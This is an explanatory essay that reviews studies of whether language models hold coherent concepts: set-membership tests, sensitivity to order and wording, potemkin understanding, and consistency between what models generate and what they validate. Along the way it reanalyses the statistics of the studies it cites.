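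The paper doesn't test whether chance could produce such low similarity when errors are so rare, but a rough calculation is possible. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of failing each question, it would fail each one about 4.8 times in 480 templates, with some random variation. Two lists of such counts would have a cosine of about 0.83, because the counts would vary little between questions. At that error rate, low similarity therefore requires errors that concentrate on particular questions, and on different questions in each format. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, however, chance alone would bring the cosine down to about 0.32, so the argument is much weaker for Qwen2.5-32B.

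The mismatch between formats is the experiment's best evidence for fragmentation. Someone defending the coherent-core view would have to say that the model uses the same procedure for every format, and that something specific to each format interferes with it on particular words.

The researchers also used Shapley values to estimate how much each small feature of a template contributed to accuracy. A Shapley value is the average difference a feature makes across combinations with the other features. The most important feature varied from model to model. Some models were consistently much more accurate when the list came before the word in question, and others when it came after. The order could plausibly matter because a model can compare the word with each item while reading the list only if the word comes first. In the Python templates, most models did worse when the program created the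 set by splitting up a line of text, and many did worse when the membership test was not inside a named function, although neither feature changes which elements the set contains.

Instructions can have a similar effect in other tasks. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to sort single sentences by topic or sentiment. Putting the instruction before the sentence, farther from where the model had to answer, lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by between 6 and 47 percentage points. The same change made little difference on two sets of longer reasoning questions. They suggest that a short sentence separated from its instruction could look like text to continue instead of text to classify, although they did not test this. If so, the models misread the task, and their errors are weak evidence about their concepts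 of topic or sentiment.

### Changing the order

To test the effect of order, Hergert and colleagues grouped questions that differed only in the order of the list and checked whether the model answered every question in a group correctly. It got at least one wrong in a few per cent of groups. This is much higher than the share of individual answers that were wrong, so they conclude that many sets have "adversarial" orderings that make a model fail.

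The comparison cannot support that conclusion by itself. A group with a listed word contains 24 orders, and one wrong answer is enough to spoil it. Suppose that 1 per cent of answers were wrong and that each failed independently of the rest, as if the model rolled a hundred-sided die every time. The share of groups with at least one error would then be:

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21

So about 21 per cent of these groups would contain an error even if every order were equally hard. The figure is about 6 per cent for groups of six orders and about 12 per cent for all groups together. Hergert and colleagues do not make this calculation. It changes what needs explaining, because the models were inconsistent less often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

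The errors must therefore cluster, so that a model that fails a question in one order is more likely to fail it in others. At one extreme, if every affected group failed in all 24 orders, an error rate of 1 per cent would affect only 1 per cent of groups. The observed share of groups with an error, a few per cent, lies between the two extremes. For example, if 1 per cent of answers were wrong and 4 per cent of groups contained an error, the model would fail an affected question in about six of its 24 orders on average.

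Clustering suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the words and the template, which stay the same within a group, and that order decides some cases that were already close. The model could have a coherent concept and face a question hard enough to test its limits, or it could be using a shortcut that responds to particular words. A systematic effect of position could also produce clusters. For example, a model that tended to miss the last word in the list would fail up to six of the 24 orders, since each word comes last in six. Breaking the errors down by position would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not report such a breakdown.

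Reordering changed the answer in some cases, such as the two lists of suits, but adding a space might have changed it too. To show that a model is sensitive to order in particular, researchers would have to compare reordering with an equally trivial change.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that a model's errors clustered on particular texts. The model chooses a topic for a text from a list of twelve, and the study gave it 270 texts with the topics in 24 random orders each. It was right 73.8 per cent of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right in all 24 orders on less than 0.1 per cent of texts, because 0.738²⁴ is less than 0.001. Instead, it was always right on 54 per cent of texts, always wrong on 14 per cent, and right in only some orders on the remaining 31 or 32 per cent. Accuracy also varied systematically with the correct topic's position in the list, from 65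 to 81 per cent. In a second version of the model, the order changed whether the answer was right on only 11 per cent of texts.

The number of orders tested can distort comparisons between lists of different lengths. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten models that choose from a list of options in a single step, and all ten were sensitive to order. They counted a question as reliably answered only if the model was right in every order they tried. By this standard, OpenAI's Decisions API, a commercial service, kept 97.8 per cent of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2 per cent with 151. But they tried as many orders as there were options, so the model had to be right 151 times on the longer list and only four times on the shorter one. If a model's errors were independent from one order to the next and it kept 97.8 per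 cent over four orders, it would keep only about 33 per cent over 151, even if it were no less accurate on the longer list. The fall is therefore weaker evidence about long lists than it appears, and the paper doesn't make this comparison.

A fairer test compares the same number of orders at every list length. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) does this with two orders per question and lists of two to 20 options. The answer still changed more often as the list grew, so longer lists make models more sensitive to order. For most questions with 20 options, one model placed 99.9 per cent of its probability on just three of them, and the order mostly affected which of those three it chose. Order had more influence when the model was less certain. These findings support the idea that order can change the answer mainly when the choice is close.

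Designers can prevent the order of the options from changing a model's answer. Liu and colleagues did this with a method called tree attention, which lets the model use the question but not the other options when it processes each option. A model trained this way was as accurate on average as an ordinary one, and an already trained model lost only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added the change without further training. The models evidently did not need the order. But designers can impose this invariance on any model, including one that understands the options poorly.

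A model can give consistent answers even if its activations differ with the order of the information, so this sensitivity is not a sign of a faulty concept. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 in shuffled order and asked for results such as G(F(3)). The better models tended to represent different orders more distinctly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86 across three versions of the task. In the hardest version, the link became uncertain once Tao allowed for model size, and none of the results show that tracking order helps.

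### When the meaning of the words interferes

A model that confuses being in a set with being related to its members should accept a removed word, such as Diamonds, more readily than an intruder, such as East. Researchers call this semantic leakage because related meanings affect an answer that should not depend on meaning. Hergert and colleagues measured it by comparing how often models wrongly answered "yes" for each kind of word. Llama-3.1-8B was 2.6 times as likely to accept a removed word as an intruder, Phi-3.5-MoE three times as likely, and Qwen2.5-32B more than 30 times as likely, though Qwen's errors were very rare.

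The paper's table shows that Llama-3.3-70B is also an exception, although the paper names Llama-3.1-70B as the only one. Llama-3.3-70B accepted removed words 0.073 per cent of the time and intruders 0.076 per cent, so neither of the two largest models showed the pattern. Two related models are too few to establish that greater size eliminates leakage, but they show that a language model can avoid it.

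One of the sets also creates an ambiguity that the paper does not mention. It lists four kinds of teeth: incisors, canines, premolars and molars. After removing "molars", the researchers sometimes asked whether the remaining set contained the "character sequence" or "string" molars. Those letters still occur inside "premolars", so a model that answered "yes" may have been right about the text. The short English templates alone include 240 with one of these phrases, and each was used with six orderings of the set, which makes 1,440 doubtful questions per model.

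That is a tiny share of the experiment, but the most accurate models made very few errors of this kind. Mistral-24B wrongly accepted a removed word only about 290 times in total, so the doubtful questions involving teeth could account for all of its leakage. Qwen2.5-32B did so about 2,000 times, so some leakage would remain even if it answered "yes" to all 1,440 doubtful questions. The three other models with the pattern made far too many errors for these questions to explain. Leakage is therefore well established in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-MoE, likely in Qwen2.5-32B and doubtful in Mistral-24B.

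Meaning can also help. With the short English templates, all seven models tended to be more accurate on sets of related words than on sets of unrelated ones, which Hergert and colleagues call semantic boosting. A tendency to say "yes" to words that fit in with the set could produce both effects. It would help with listed words and hurt with removed ones, and most of the questions were about listed words.

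But part of the boosting may come from the mix of questions. Only related sets had intruder questions, so listed words made up 67 per cent of the questions about related sets and 80 per cent of those about unrelated sets. The averages appear to include every question about a set. If they do, a model that misses only listed words would make a sixth fewer errors on related sets even if meaning had no influence. Mistral-24B and the two 70B models come close to missing only listed words. Comparing the sets on listed words alone would remove the problem.

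With numbers, however, most models made more errors on related sets, such as 100, 102, 104 and 106, than on unrelated ones in the Python templates that use the built-in membership test. The two 70B models still did better on the related sets. Related numbers also look alike, so a model might confuse them because of their digits rather than their meaning.

The mixed-mechanism view explains leakage best, since it predicts errors where a shortcut and the general method disagree. The fragmentation view predicts that leakage should depend on the format, but the published rates combine English with Python, so they don't show whether it does. The researchers leave it to later experiments to test whether people show the same weakness on these questions.

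### Different models fail on different questions

If some of the questions were hard or unclear in themselves, different models should fail on the same ones. To test this, Hergert and colleagues measured how often two models were both wrong on the same prompt. On their scale, 0 means as often as chance would predict and 1 means the two models always fail together. Most pairs scored above 0 but fairly low. Only the two 70B Llama models, which are closely related, had much overlap in their errors. On many templates, one or two models gave perfect results and the others did not.

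Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same thing in larger and newer models. They placed thousands of meaningless invented words before questions from four standard tests. The success rate of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 rose on some questions and fell on others, and these changes cancelled out, so its overall accuracy moved by less than one percentage point on each test. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its success rate fell by up to 12 percentage points on average. For Mistral-Large-3, the corresponding average drop reached 53 points.

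The researchers asked every question 20 times with the invented words and 20 times without them, then subtracted the changes in success rate expected from random variation. On two of the tests, the average correlation between models in the remaining changes was zero. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its success rate would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

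These results make it unlikely that bad questions cause most of the errors, and they suggest that each model has its own set of close decisions. They are less helpful for choosing between the views, because two models could have different collections of habits, or both could have a sound concept and be uncertain about different cases.

### How much comes from the test itself

Some apparent failures come from the way researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 phrasings of each question. On one science test, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the phrasing. These scores were based on the probabilities the model gave to fixed answer options. When another language model judged whether the full answers were correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across phrasings fell from 28 percentage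 points to half a point.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own work. When they asked for written reasoning, accuracy on the same science test appeared to fall from 71–90 per cent to 10–20 per cent. Their program had looked for the answer at the start of the reply or of its last line, and most of the loss disappeared when they corrected this. Vague instructions also contribute. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that models gave better and steadier results when the prompt clearly stated the task and the allowed answers.

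Individual answers can change even when average accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers and found that only 73 per cent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 phrasings. The figure was 86 per cent for Gemma-2 on the science test. If Gemma-2's errors were independent, its accuracy of about 90 per cent would give a figure of about 29 per cent, so its errors also tend to fall on the same questions.

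Scoring problems can explain only a small part of the set-membership results. The scoring program could not classify about 85,000 answers, but even if all of them were correct, about nine tenths of the errors would remain. The paper doesn't report how many of the unclassified answers came from each model, so they might still matter for a model such as Qwen2.5-32B, which made only about 9,400 errors.

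Another complaint is that some wordings are odd. Few people would ask whether a set contains a "character sequence". Hergert and colleagues reply that they chose prompts they considered clear and natural, that they wanted to study errors rather than achieve the highest score, and that some of their templates worked perfectly with every model. However, none of those was a short English template. One short template that failed at least once with every model asks whether the set [North, South, West, East] includes the string North. A template that always worked begins by stating that a set consists of certain character sequences, in quotation marks and curly braces, and then asks about one of them. It uses the same odd phrase but makes it clearer what the elements are. Some errors on short questions may therefore be misreadings.

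The models were also fairly small and are now old. Size did not reliably predict accuracy in the experiment, where Qwen2.5-32B made about a fifth as many errors as either 70B model. Karmakar and Chatterjee likewise found no reliable link between size and sensitivity to phrasing in ten models with one to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). But neither study included the strongest models of its time, and the set-membership experiment leaves unanswered the most important objection, that its models had to reply in one word.

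### Stronger models and written reasoning

Models that reason in writing are much steadier. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from a law school admission test and then shuffled the answer options. Shuffling changed whether the model answered correctly on 0.5 per cent of questions for GPT-5, up to 6.2 per cent for the other larger models, and 25 to 30 per cent for two small models.

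The change in order may not have caused even these changes. When Ku asked the same question five times without shuffling, GPT-5 gave the same answer every time on 92.8 per cent of questions, and the small models on only 35 to 45 per cent. Gains and losses from shuffling were also about equal. Most of the instability in the small models therefore looks like random variation. Instructions also made little difference to GPT-5, which scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent whether Ku gave it no special instructions, gave it a detailed method or told it to reply with a single letter. In all these tests the models could reason before replying.

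To isolate the effect of order, researchers have to compare reordering a question with repeating it unchanged. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) makes this comparison using puzzles about people standing in a line. The model reads statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in shuffled order, for lines of four to 1,024 people, and has to say whether one person is in front of another. The question is always about the two people at the ends, so one statement that mentions either of them is enough to answer it. Much of the task is therefore finding a name in a long list, which is fairly similar to testing set membership.

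| Change to the puzzle | GPT-4.1: same answer | GPT-5: same answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, same prompt sent again | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Statements in a different order | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Every statement reworded | 80.2% | 81.4% |

Both models answered without written reasoning. Reordering the statements reduced agreement by only 3 or 4 percentage points beyond what repetition did. Rewording them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", reduced it much more. When the same puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent, and it answered "yes" 78 per cent of the time although only half the correct answers were "yes".

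Written reasoning removed most of the inconsistency. GPT-5.4, a later model, gave the same answer to the original and reworded puzzles 79.2 per cent of the time without reasoning, 96.0 per cent with a little reasoning and 99.4 per cent with a lot. The coherent-core view predicts this. The rule stayed the same, and the model applied it almost every time once it could keep a record of its steps.

Even when it reasoned at length, GPT-5.4 solved only 65 per cent of the reworded puzzles in a separate test with 2,048 people, compared with 94 per cent of the original ones. Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they chose which statements to reword, so the length of the list may not be the only cause. Qwen3.5-27B was almost perfectly consistent when it finished reasoning, but it often reached the length limit before it had an answer.

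Other studies report that reasoning models still respond to order and that reasoning does not always help:

- *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that the order of the conditions in a logical puzzle significantly changed the accuracy of reasoning models. For one type of puzzle, shuffling improved it, apparently because the original order placed misleading conditions next to each other.
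- *SyntaxBench* (2026) used simple tasks with letters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning made no real difference to one model on the easiest tasks and made another worse at palindromes. The paper suggests that when a model can already do a task, writing out steps adds opportunities for error.
- *BrainBench* (2026) tested common sense and found gains of up to 33 percentage points from reasoning in some categories and losses in others.
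- *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five leading models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to detect a small effect in either direction.

None of these studies repeats the set-membership questions with a leading model, so the closest evidence comes from the puzzles about lines of people. On those puzzles, the same model was inconsistent when it had to answer at once but almost always consistent when it could write out its steps. Someone who thinks models' concepts are fragmented can reply that written reasoning is a different procedure. A model can apply the rule correctly in writing even if its immediate answers come from a mixture of habits. To find out whether the two procedures share a concept, researchers would have to check whether the rule a model can state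 and follow in writing also guides its immediate answers.

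## Do models use a concept in the way they define it?

A model can state a rule correctly and then break it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and its explanation was clear and correct. But when it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. It seemed to recognise this when the researchers showed it those words.

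GPT-4o may have learned the rule but fail to apply it when writing, or it may rely on separate mechanisms to explain, write and judge. One example isn't enough to tell which is true, so the researchers developed a general theory of such failures and measured how common they are.

### Keystones and potemkins

The theory starts with the set X of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. As before, an interpretation f marks each string as valid (1) or not (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people have in practice, and F_l is the set that language models could have. The argument that exams work for people amounts to the claim that F_h is small.

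Formally, a keystone S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept in a way that humans do can get every question in S right. Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only two ways, either correctly or as a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables. The table compares both interpretations with that of an imaginary model.

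| String | Correct (f*) | Mistaken person | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Definition: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two human interpretations disagree about every string, so any one of the four is a keystone. A person who accepts the 5-7-5 definition must have the correct interpretation, because the only other human interpretation rejects it. The model accepts this definition too, but it also accepts the 5-8-5 poem, so it classifies the keystone correctly without having the correct interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. Each string that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin. If a model defined a set correctly and then gave the wrong answer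 about East, that answer would be a potemkin.

Exams designed for people are therefore valid for models if F_l = F_h, or even if F_l is only a subset of F_h. Otherwise, a model that scores 95 per cent on an exam should score about 95 per cent on more questions of the same kind, but the score is not evidence that it can use the concept in other tasks.

Whether a question is a keystone depends on which interpretations F_h contains. A student might memorise the definition of a haiku but accept any short poem in three lines, and so give the same answers as the imaginary model. If F_h included this student's interpretation, the definition would no longer be a keystone, although the 5-8-5 poem still would be. We would have to study people to find out how many resemble this student, because the theory does not determine it.

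Potemkins don't necessarily show that a concept is fragmented, either. The imaginary model always gives the same verdict on a given string, so it has a single interpretation, even if no human shares it. To detect fragmentation, researchers have to compare a model's answers with one another.

### How often models failed to use what they had defined

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. The models passed it 94.2 per cent of the time, or about 211 times out of 224. The researchers then set three kinds of task:

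- Classification: decide whether an example is an instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
- Generation: write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it does, or does not, fit the concept. A model might have to complete a haiku with a missing part.

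The potemkin rate measures how often a model answers wrongly about concepts it has defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers on that task to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5 per cent of classification answers were wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40 per cent were wrong.

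The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. The following shares of wrong answers are simple averages over the seven models, calculated from the paper's detailed results with the doubling removed:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

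In game theory the models were fairly good at recognising instances of a concept and bad at producing them, but with psychological biases it was the other way round. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the particular tasks. If the main problem were a general gap between stating a concept and using it, we would expect more similar results across subjects.

In one game-theory task, a model had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs for two players so that a set number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, which means that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Sometimes all the numbers also had to be different. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still fail this task if they couldn't use trial and error on paper. Gemini-2.0 failed all nine of its game-theory generation tasks, but nine answers are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. Game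 theory accounts for 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects results in that subject.

The biases raise a different problem, because it takes judgement to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post shows the "spotlight effect" (overestimating how much other people notice them). The researchers treated the majority verdict of three psychologists as correct, but a model that disagreed with it could have misunderstood the concept or read the post differently.

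Difficulty probably does not explain everything, though. Some tasks were easy, such as deciding whether two words almost rhyme, but the models still misclassified more than a quarter of the literary examples. Reasoning in writing did not reliably help, either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misclassified only 9 per cent of the game-theory examples, the best result of any model in that subject. But overall it was no better at generation than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, and it was worse at editing, with 52 per cent wrong against 36 per cent. This counts against the coherent-core view, which predicts that a model will use a concept as it defines it once it can write down its steps.

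### Is a correct definition a good keystone?

Students often memorise definitions without learning to apply them, and many people can recognise a sonnet but not define one. A correct definition may therefore be weak evidence that a person understands a concept. It is probably even weaker evidence for a language model, which may have read the same definition thousands of times. We can't tell from the benchmark whether models use a concept better when they define it correctly, because only about 13 definitions were incorrect, too few for a comparison.

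Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they made the keystone harder by requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. They then counted a model as understanding the concept only if it answered ten more classification questions correctly. The harder keystones improved the results only modestly. But ten correct answers out of ten is a strict standard. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

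A more serious gap is that the researchers gave none of these tasks to people. They judged from selected examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That may be true of those examples, but the theory is about how models differ from people, and the researchers did not measure F_h, the human half of the comparison. The benchmark therefore shows that models often define a concept correctly and then fail to use it, but not that people would fail much less often.

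Other researchers have found similar gaps with different tasks. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that flawlessly explain how to compare decimals but cannot do it reliably, and likens them to patients who can describe an action but not perform it. In one test from *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly identified what a character knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time, but applied this correctly to questions about the character's behaviour only 27.5 per cent of the time.

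The size of that gap depended heavily on the test. Across models, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on the test just described but was at most 8.5 points on another, and on a third a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. The researchers also closed part of the gap by changing how they ran the models. A gap that varies this much between tests and can be partly closed fits the mixed-mechanism view best, though a defender of the coherent-core view could argue that the recovered part shows competence the models already had.

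Some failures come from how a model processes text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry", which is hard for a model that receives tokens instead of letters. Syllables and rhymes may cause similar trouble, so failing to write a haiku is weaker evidence of a faulty concept than failing to spot a sunk cost.

### Models as judges of their own examples

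Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts, or 2,880 examples, and then had each model judge its own examples. They measured incoherence as the rate at which these judgments disagreed with the original labels, doubled so that 1 again means no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 according to the paper's text, but from 0.03 to 0.64 in its table of overall scores.

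They also designed an automatic procedure that needs no list of concepts or human markers:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, then rewrites the answer to include a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades both versions. It should pass the original and fail the altered one.

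The average score on this procedure was 0.62, which the researchers describe as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. This score is also doubled, but the table gives the actual rates of disagreement for both tests.

| Model | Disagreed about its own examples | Disagreed in the automatic procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude-3.5 | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| GPT-o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
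| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

Seven of the nine models were inconsistent on their own examples less than 10 per cent of the time. Those seven averaged about 5.5 per cent, and GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 raise the overall average to 11 per cent. Claude-3.5 was inconsistent on 52 per cent of its own game-theory examples, slightly worse than guessing. But for most of the models, the result is better evidence of consistency than of incoherence.

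A disagreement between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes failing to generate a fact, such as answering "London" when asked for the capital of France, from failing to verify it, such as rejecting the statement that Paris is the capital. If GPT-4o writes a faulty game and then correctly rejects it, the mistake was in writing the game, just as someone can draw a horse badly and still see that the drawing is bad. Agreement doesn't prove that the concept is correct either, because a person who believed that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would approve every one they wrote that way.

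### Is 0.62 a lower bound?

The share of cases in which a model rejects its own answer is a lower bound on the share that contain an error. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. Some errors are missed, because a model can also give a wrong answer and then accept it.

In one of the paper's examples, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new one: if my father's grandfather and your mother's grandfather were brothers, how are we related? It answered "third cousins" but did not agree with that answer when grading it. The answer was right, so the error in this case was in the grading. The two brothers are our great-grandfathers, so our closest shared ancestors are their parents. Those are our great-great-grandparents, which makes us third cousins.

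The argument supports a lower bound of 31 per cent, the average rate of disagreement before doubling. It does not support 62 per cent, because the true share of cases with an error could be exactly 31 per cent. The doubled figure measures the model against a coin toss and is not a share of cases, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.40 for generation, which the researchers did not double.

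Even the 31 per cent is a lower bound on errors, not on misunderstandings. The grading instructions required all of an answer's reasoning to be completely correct, so the model might fail a good answer over a detail. A model also counts as having contradicted itself if it is asked to insert an error into an answer, fails to do so, and then rightly passes the result.

The procedure also penalises lenient graders heavily. A model that passed every answer would disagree with itself on all the altered answers and none of the originals. That is half the time, which gives a score of 1, the same as guessing. Gemini-2.0 disagreed with itself nearly as often, 43 per cent of the time. The published scores combine the original and altered answers, so they don't show whether its disagreements came mainly from missing the errors it had been told to insert.

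The two tests rank the models differently. Claude-3.5 is second worst at judging its own examples but best in the automatic procedure, while Gemini-2.0 is among the better models on the first test and the worst on the second. Across the nine models, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish that doing well on one test goes with doing badly on the other, but there is no sign that both tests measure how fragmented a model's concepts are. They may depend on different skills, since one uses short examples of chosen concepts and the other uses full answers to exam-style questions with subtle errors.

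### Earlier work on generating and validating

Comparing what a model writes with what it accepts is an older idea. *RankAlign* (2025) credits Li and colleagues, West and colleagues, and Hu and Frank with earlier work on the "generator-validator gap", in which a model produces answers that it does not confirm, or confirms answers that it would be unlikely to produce. *RankAlign* measures the gap across many possible answers by calculating how well the model's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of producing each answer correlate with its log-odds of confirming that answer.

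A low correlation can occur even when a model's knowledge is consistent. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that the probability of producing an answer depends on how common its words are as well as on whether it is right. If helium and oganesson are both correct answers to a question, a good validator should accept both with near certainty, but a model will still produce "helium" far more often. Similarly, a model may recognise an unusual example of a sunk cost even if it rarely produces one.

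*UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that the gap between how well models answer questions and how well they judge answers tended to widen as models became more capable, though the trend was noisy. The model that answers best is also not always the best judge, as OpenAI's o3 was a stronger validator than Gemini 2.5 Pro but not stronger at answering.

*RankAlign* trained models to be more likely to confirm the answers they were more likely to produce, which narrowed the gap by 31.8 per cent on average. But this training could also make a model more confident about its own mistakes, so greater agreement afterwards would not show that its concepts had improved.

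### A larger test with newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It measured generator-evaluator consistency, which is how often a model, when judging its own output, agrees that the output has the property the researchers asked for. The questions came from five collections covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. Each model named the concept behind a question in at most three words, which produced 491 different concepts, and then took one or more of 12 tests. The study collected 3,951 pairs of output and judgement.

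The tests fall into three families:

- Changed questions. The model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, then tries to answer it. For example, it might change 3 + 5 to 3 + 15 while keeping the options 8, 9 and 10, so that the right answer becomes "none of the above".
- Explanations. The model answers a question with reasoning that is sound, wrong or incomplete, as instructed, and then says whether the answer fits that description.
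- Examples and properties. The model writes an example, a non-example, or a list of examples or properties, and then says whether it fits the concept as intended.

Guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, so the researchers adjusted the scores. If C is the rate of agreement and p is the rate expected from guessing, the adjusted score is (C − p)/(1 − p). For a yes-or-no test p is 1/2, so 90 per cent agreement becomes 0.8. The next table gives unadjusted rates for eight of the tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shown separately.

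| What the model had to write | All ten models agreed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 83% | 58% |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% | 62% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% | 87% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% | 23% |
| A non-example | 83% | 84% |
| An example with attributes that all apply | 89% | 39% |
| An example with attributes that do not all apply | 96% | 100% |
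| A list of examples | 80% | 26% |

The models also accepted 94 per cent of their own single examples and 89 per cent of their lists of properties. Most models were usually consistent in simple uses of a concept, but much less often when asked to recognise incomplete reasoning.

Some of the disagreements have ordinary explanations. One bad item makes a whole list wrong, so a model that accepted each of ten examples 97 per cent of the time, independently, would accept the whole list only about 74 per cent of the time. Vague attributes have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 wrote that the six-yard line at a football stadium was clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, and then denied that all three descriptions were true. Its answer may have changed only on "strategically important".

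The results on the changed questions are harder to dismiss. When GPT-5.2 had rewritten a question so that "none of the above" should be correct, it chose that option only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the margin of error suggests that there were only about 13 such questions. GPT-5.2 may also have rewritten some of them badly, leaving a different option correct, and then chosen that option. Gemini 2.5 chose the intended option 77 per cent of the time.

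The contradictions were mostly repeatable. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the pairs five times each, and an average of 92.3 per cent of the repetitions matched the most common result for their pair. If each result were a coin toss, the average would be about 69 per cent. For pairs where the most common result was a disagreement, it was 87.6 per cent. Most of the disagreements must therefore come from something about each case rather than chance, but the cause could be a fragmented concept, a badly written example or an obstacle that affects the model every time.

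### When agreeing only takes a "yes"

In 10 of the 12 tests, the consistent answer is always "yes". For instance, after writing a non-example, the model has to say whether the text is an invalid example, so "yes" is still the consistent answer. A program that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on all 10 without having any concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate a tendency to answer "yes", which they call endorsement bias, from real consistency.

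The models do not all simply answer "yes", because then they would have agreed far more often about incomplete reasoning. But a tendency to answer "no" can also look like incoherence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge that at least one attribute in a set did not apply. It rejected 61 per cent of the sets that it had written to be right and all of those that it had written to be wrong. A model that applied one strict, coherent standard would give these results, and so would one that doubted any long list.

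The tendency to say "yes" may also explain part of the change in GPT-4o's results between the two studies. In the 2025 study, it disagreed with itself on 32 per cent of its own examples, the worst result of the nine models. In the 2026 study, it agreed with itself between 88 and 100 per cent of the time on at least four of the six tests of examples and properties. The earlier study always asked whether the text was an instance, and half of the examples were non-instances, so a model that always said "yes" would have been wrong half the time. In the later study, always saying "yes" would have produced a perfect score on those tests.

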